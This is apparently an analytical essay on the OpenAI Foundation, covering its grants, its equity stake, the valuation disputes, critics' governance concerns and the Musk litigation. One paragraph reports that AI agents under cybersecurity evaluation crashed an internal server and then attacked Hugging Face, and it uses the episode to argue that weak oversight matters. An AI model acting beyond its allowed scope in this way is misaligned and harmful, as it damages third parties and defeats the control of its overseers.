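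The 2026 figures are less solid than those for 2025. The filing stops at 31 December 2025, so the $1 billion figure presumably comes from the Foundation itself. It is plausible, since the main programmes and grants announced since March, including the $100 million for the Common Health Coalition and the full budgets for jobs and cities, add up to about $800 million. If Taylor used "invest" to mean approving the money, the Foundation met its March promise about four months early. If the money has to reach recipients, the Foundation still has a good deal to pay by March 2027.

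The $167 billion in the filing is a poor guide to how much cash the Foundation can use. Of that, $140.2 billion is the estimated value of shares in a company that was not listed on a stock exchange, and universities need cash to pay their researchers. To raise cash, the Foundation would have to find private buyers, borrow against its shares or get money from the company. Private buyers usually appear when a company raises funds or arranges a sale for its existing shareholders, and the company often limits who can sell and how much. The other $26.8 billion is in rights to shares, which are even harder to turn into cash.

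Raising $1 billion a year should be manageable, since the Foundation would need to sell less than 1% of its shares at the 2025 valuation. Raising the full $25 billion would mean selling nearly 5% of the whole company, and a sale that large might push down the price of the Foundation's remaining shares. A stock market listing would make selling easier, though large shareholders often have to wait several months afterward to sell. In his March update, Taylor did not explain where the cash for the first $1 billion would come from.

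Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Beaty that tax forms are poorly suited to judging whether OpenAI is achieving its charitable mission. He said the forms report on finances, but it is equally important whether the company's product serves humanity.

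## Critics' arguments that the giving does not fulfil the purpose

Critics dispute that grants for causes such as Alzheimer's research and legal aid show the nonprofit is fulfilling its purpose, though hardly anyone objects to the causes themselves. They argue that the money serves the wrong purpose, that the public was owed more of it, that it is given out too slowly, and that the people giving it are too close to the company. Some want the nonprofit to control OpenAI more tightly, while others want it to separate from the company and take its money with it.

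### Grants in place of control

Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), signed by former OpenAI employees, law professors, economists and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, argued to the two attorneys general that no price could be high enough for the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. The certificate binds the nonprofit's assets to making AGI benefit all of humanity. The signatories argued that control of a leading AI company is worth more for this purpose than anything the nonprofit could buy with the proceeds, because nobody is selling that much influence over AGI. They compared the plan to a nonprofit for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other charitable work.

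Critics could also cite OpenAI's own statements. Greg Brockman, its president, said in 2019 that the goal was to make sure AGI goes well for the world, whoever builds it. The OpenAI Charter, the organization's statement of principles, commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to start helping that project. Critics could argue that the company's growth cannot be the nonprofit's purpose if serving that purpose might require OpenAI to stop competing.

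The simplest reply is that OpenAI dropped the plan the letter attacked. Taylor points out that the Foundation controls the company and shares its mission. That control has had some effect. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, that its questions had delayed others, and that the company had not pushed back.

The purpose also seems wide enough to cover most of the grants. If AI can help find a treatment that no company would pay to test, paying for the test spreads the technology's benefits. Not for Private Gain (2026) now accepts that the Foundation's grantmaking areas are aligned with its mission. The arts grants are harder to justify, since a searchable jazz archive has little to do with AGI and the community fund supports only US groups. Still, a court would probably defer to the directors on sums this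 small.

The critics have a stronger argument about control. Before the recapitalization, the mission took priority over profit in every decision. It now does so only in decisions about safety and security, which may exclude matters such as lobbying. Altman told Congress in 2023 that the nonprofit alone would govern AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. Neither safeguard remains, which Not For Private Gain called "a poignant loss".

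The Hugging Face hack shows why grants cannot make up for weak oversight. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. AI agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. The company patched the server and resumed its evaluations three days later, and the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Stopping those tests would have taken authority over the company, which a grant to outside safety researchers does not provide.

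Outsiders do not know whether the Safety and Security Committee heard about the earlier warning signs. Its members are part-time directors, and Not for Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. When a lawyer asked Taylor at trial whether the nonprofit employed anyone for AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part that "ensures safety". That reasonably describes where the researchers work, but it leaves out the power of the nonprofit's committee to halt a release.

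### What the public was owed

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 nonprofits, labour groups and foundations, has led the argument about the value of the charity's interest in OpenAI. The coalition says a charity built OpenAI's business with tax-exempt money. It argues that if private investors are to own most of the business, the charity must receive the full value of its interest, and an independent party must check the price.

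The coalition's model is the conversion of California's nonprofit health insurers in the 1990s. Blue Cross of California and others had to preserve their charitable assets for the public before they could become for-profit companies. The money went to new foundations with their own boards, including The California Endowment, which Robert Ross of the Commission later ran.

Estimates of what OpenAI's nonprofit owned vary widely. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* put it at more than $300 billion, roughly the value of the whole company in spring 2025. That seems too high, because it leaves nothing for the investors who had paid for most of the computing. Press reports from 2023 put the nonprofit's share at about 2% of the equity. Judged by that figure alone, a 26% stake would be a large gain.

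The 2% figure excludes the nonprofit's right to all profits above the investors' caps, which was the valuable part. In a simplified calculation, let C be the company value at which every investor reaches the cap, and V the company's final value. If V exceeds C, the old arrangement would have given the nonprofit 0.02C + (V − C). The new one gives it 0.26V, before counting the warrant or any dilution.

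| Final value of the company | Nonprofit's share under the old terms | Nonprofit's share under the new terms |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the caps | 2% | 26% |
| 1.3 times the caps | about 25% | 26% |
| Twice the caps | 51% | 26% |
| Ten times the caps | 90% | 26% |

The exchange therefore leaves the nonprofit better off if OpenAI is very successful but falls short of what its founders predicted, and worse off if their predictions come true. In 2019 OpenAI said that success would bring "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed investors and employees. The warrant may reduce the nonprofit's loss in that case, but OpenAI has not published the warrant's size or the details of the caps, so outsiders cannot put real numbers into the table.

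OpenAI has two good answers to these critics. The Foundation's stake is much larger than the one under discussion in January 2025, and the Foundation can start spending it now instead of waiting for profits that may never come. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that OpenAI's lawyers told the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the stake was worth roughly $200 billion. That is more than it was worth in 2025, although new investors have probably reduced the Foundation's percentage. In March 2026 the company raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22%, worth around $190 billion.

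Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity, and Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity write that no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation received fair value in the exchange. Delaware did hire the bank Moelis to examine the deal, but any figure the bank put on what the nonprofit gave up does not seem to be public. According to the Economic Security Project, the coalition has asked Bonta for a third-party valuation before the company sells shares on the stock market. Bracy and Aguilar think a court or regulator could still order OpenAI to transfer more equity.

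### The 5% comparison

Don Howard, who heads the James Irvine Foundation in California, called the first community grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money" for an organization with OpenAI's resources. Not for Private Gain compares the Foundation's giving with the 5% a year required of private foundations. On assets of $167 billion, 5% would be about $8.35 billion. The Foundation's grants in 2025 came to 0.025% of its year-end assets, and the roughly $1 billion it approved in 2026 came to 0.6%.

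Not for Private Gain also argues that the timing of the giving matters. Altman said in August 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of that year. If the people in charge believe that, money for safeguards is most useful now, and a dollar spent on biosecurity in 2035 may be worth very little.

The 5% rule for private foundations does not legally apply to the OpenAI Foundation. American tax law treats a charity as a private foundation unless it meets one of several tests, most of which concern public support or the kind of work it does. In *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, the legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains why the nonprofit still qualifies as a public charity despite its new name.

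The 2025 percentage is also unfair because the Foundation received its shares on 28 October. Private foundations generally count an asset only for the part of the year they hold it, and they have until the end of the following year to pay. Under these rules, leaving aside the old interest that the shares replaced, the Foundation would owe roughly $1.5 billion by the end of 2026 and 5% for the first full year by the end of 2027. It has approved about $1 billion but paid several hundred million, and the rule counts only money paid. So it would be behind a private foundation's schedule, though by much less than 0.025% suggests.

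Making the nonprofit pay out faster by having the tax authorities reclassify it as a private foundation could take away the control that Not for Private Gain most wants it to keep. A separate rule generally stops a private foundation and its insiders from together holding more than 20% of a company's voting shares. The OpenAI Foundation holds more than that, and its special stock elects the whole board.

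There are also practical excuses for a slow start. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, its shares are hard to sell, and hurried grants are often bad ones. These were convincing in the first months but get weaker every quarter, particularly for AI resilience, where the need is supposedly urgent and the Foundation has been slowest to name recipients. The Foundation still had no chief executive in September 2026.

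### Nine directors on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee. Overlapping boards are normal when a parent owns all of a subsidiary, because their interests are the same, but outsiders own about three-quarters of this company and want a return. A director who thinks a release should wait has to put the mission first on the Foundation's board while also considering growth as a member of the company's board.

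Some critics question whether the nonprofit is independent of the company. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, describes it as "little more than a rubber stamp" and wants the attorneys general to dissolve it and put the value of its assets to charitable use. Aguilar asks in *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2026) whether it is a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Bracy objects to who decides on the grants, and calls the foundation a glorified corporate social responsibility programme whether it spends $50 million or $50 billion.

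Many of the directors also have business ties to OpenAI. *Not for Private Gain* found such ties for six of the ten directors who were serving before Paul Christiano joined, drawing partly on *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of documents by two watchdog groups, The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, a major customer, and the two directors appointed in July 2026 head banks that use OpenAI's products. The *OpenAI Report Card* lists a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held personal stakes. These deals are the company's and do not show that anyone misused a grant, but they make it harder to believe that the same people will always notice when the charity's interests differ from the company's.

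The settlement requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, and directors who serve on both boards must take annual training in their duties. But the company's own board decides who counts as independent. Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, shows that a charity can control a successful business and still give away large sums every year. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, critics of OpenAI point out that the Danish foundation has a fully independent board.

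The grants themselves could serve the company by winning it friends or customers. Not For Private Gain gives the example of a programme that tackles unemployment by teaching people to use ChatGPT. More worryingly, the Foundation might avoid safety research likely to expose problems in OpenAI's models. Tofel (2026) estimates in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* that OpenAI has given US newsrooms $25 million in cash in the last few years, far more than Microsoft or Google. He thinks newsrooms need the money but urges caution about taking so much from a company they have to cover.

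In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, which helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft also joined, apparently with company money. If OpenAI's for-profit company would otherwise have paid a share, the Foundation has saved shareholders that expense.

The OpenAI Foundation makes its community grants unrestricted and does not steer recipients towards OpenAI's products, which is the strongest evidence against the critics' view. PICO California, a network of faith and community organizers, belongs to the EyesOnOpenAI coalition and still received $450,000. Its director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, said that the application was fairly light and that the grant put no limits on advocacy beyond those that apply to all charities. PICO planned to stay in the coalition and keep pressing the Foundation to give more. The choice of recipient and the grant's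 conditions are evidence that the company was not trying to buy silence.

The choice of staff is less clear-cut. Zaremba and Makanju came from OpenAI, while Trefethen had spent years making grants elsewhere. Not for Private Gain criticises the board but describes Zaremba and Trefethen as promising hires. Zaremba knows better than most professional grantmakers where AI models are dangerous, but he may also find it harder than they would to fund OpenAI's harshest critics. The resilience grants will be the best test of whether he funds them, once the Foundation publishes more of those grants.

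Some critics also dismissed the Commission as public relations. Aguilar called it a distraction when OpenAI announced it, and its members had no further role after it reported. But it recommended an independent board and continued supervision by two attorneys general, which a publicity exercise would be unlikely to do. Ross told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he saw an "epic struggle between mission and profit" inside the company. The Commission seems to have done honest work, and OpenAI seems to have used the parts it liked.

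OpenAI has lost some goodwill by how it has treated its critics. During the Musk case, it subpoenaed several nonprofits, including the San Francisco Foundation, for internal messages about their organizing and funding, to look for links to Musk. Ross found the subpoenas "distressing".

### What the courts have decided

No court has ruled on whether OpenAI's restructuring or its giving fulfils the charitable purpose. Musk's lawsuit came closest. He argued that his early donations created a charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI had accepted the money on binding terms and could not later use it to build a business for private gain. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring immediately, but she strongly indicated that she would be inclined to stop it if such a trust existed, Fortune (2025) reported. In January 2026 she found the evidence unclear but let the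 claim go to trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo compared OpenAI's structure to a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations had no conditions attached and were too unspecific to create a trust. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge agreed and dismissed the claims. The Decoder (2026) noted that the verdict form covered only the time limit, so the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

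Musk said he would appeal, and there seems to have been no ruling on the appeal by December 2026. Even a victory might not settle the wider dispute, because his claim rested on the terms of his own donations, which he put at $38 million according to the Daily Journal. Whether the board is following the nonprofit's certificate today is a separate question, mainly for the attorneys general. Their decision not to object to the restructuring was a settlement, not a judgment on it.

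### Where the sides part

OpenAI and its best-informed critics both accept that the nonprofit should oversee the company and make grants, and neither considers the health programme improper. They disagree about whether generous giving can excuse weak oversight. The wording of the certificate favours the critics, since a cure for Alzheimer's would not make a dangerous AI system safer. Unlike Not for Private Gain, EyesOnOpenAI and Public Citizen would rather have the assets under independent control, because they doubt that this board will ever restrain the company.

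The dispute over value is partly about facts that OpenAI could readily publish, namely the old profit caps and the size of the warrant. The rest depends on forecasts of how much OpenAI will earn. Anyone who expects AGI to produce almost unlimited wealth should think the nonprofit sold its claim for too little, while those who expect OpenAI to become another large technology company should think it got a good deal. Altman's public predictions put him in the first group.

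The argument about speed also depends on forecasts, but the case for spending quickly is much stronger for resilience than for health. An open health dataset will probably still be useful if it arrives a few years late, whereas protection against an engineered virus has to exist before somebody releases one.

Accountability is the hardest point to resolve because the people the nonprofit exists to serve cannot sue it. Investors can sue the company to protect their own interests, which may push it further from the mission. Bracy and Aguilar have turned to federal securities regulators, whose job is to protect investors. That leaves the attorneys general of two states to hold the nonprofit accountable. The subpoenas they are known to have served since the settlement concern a hacking incident, not the grants.
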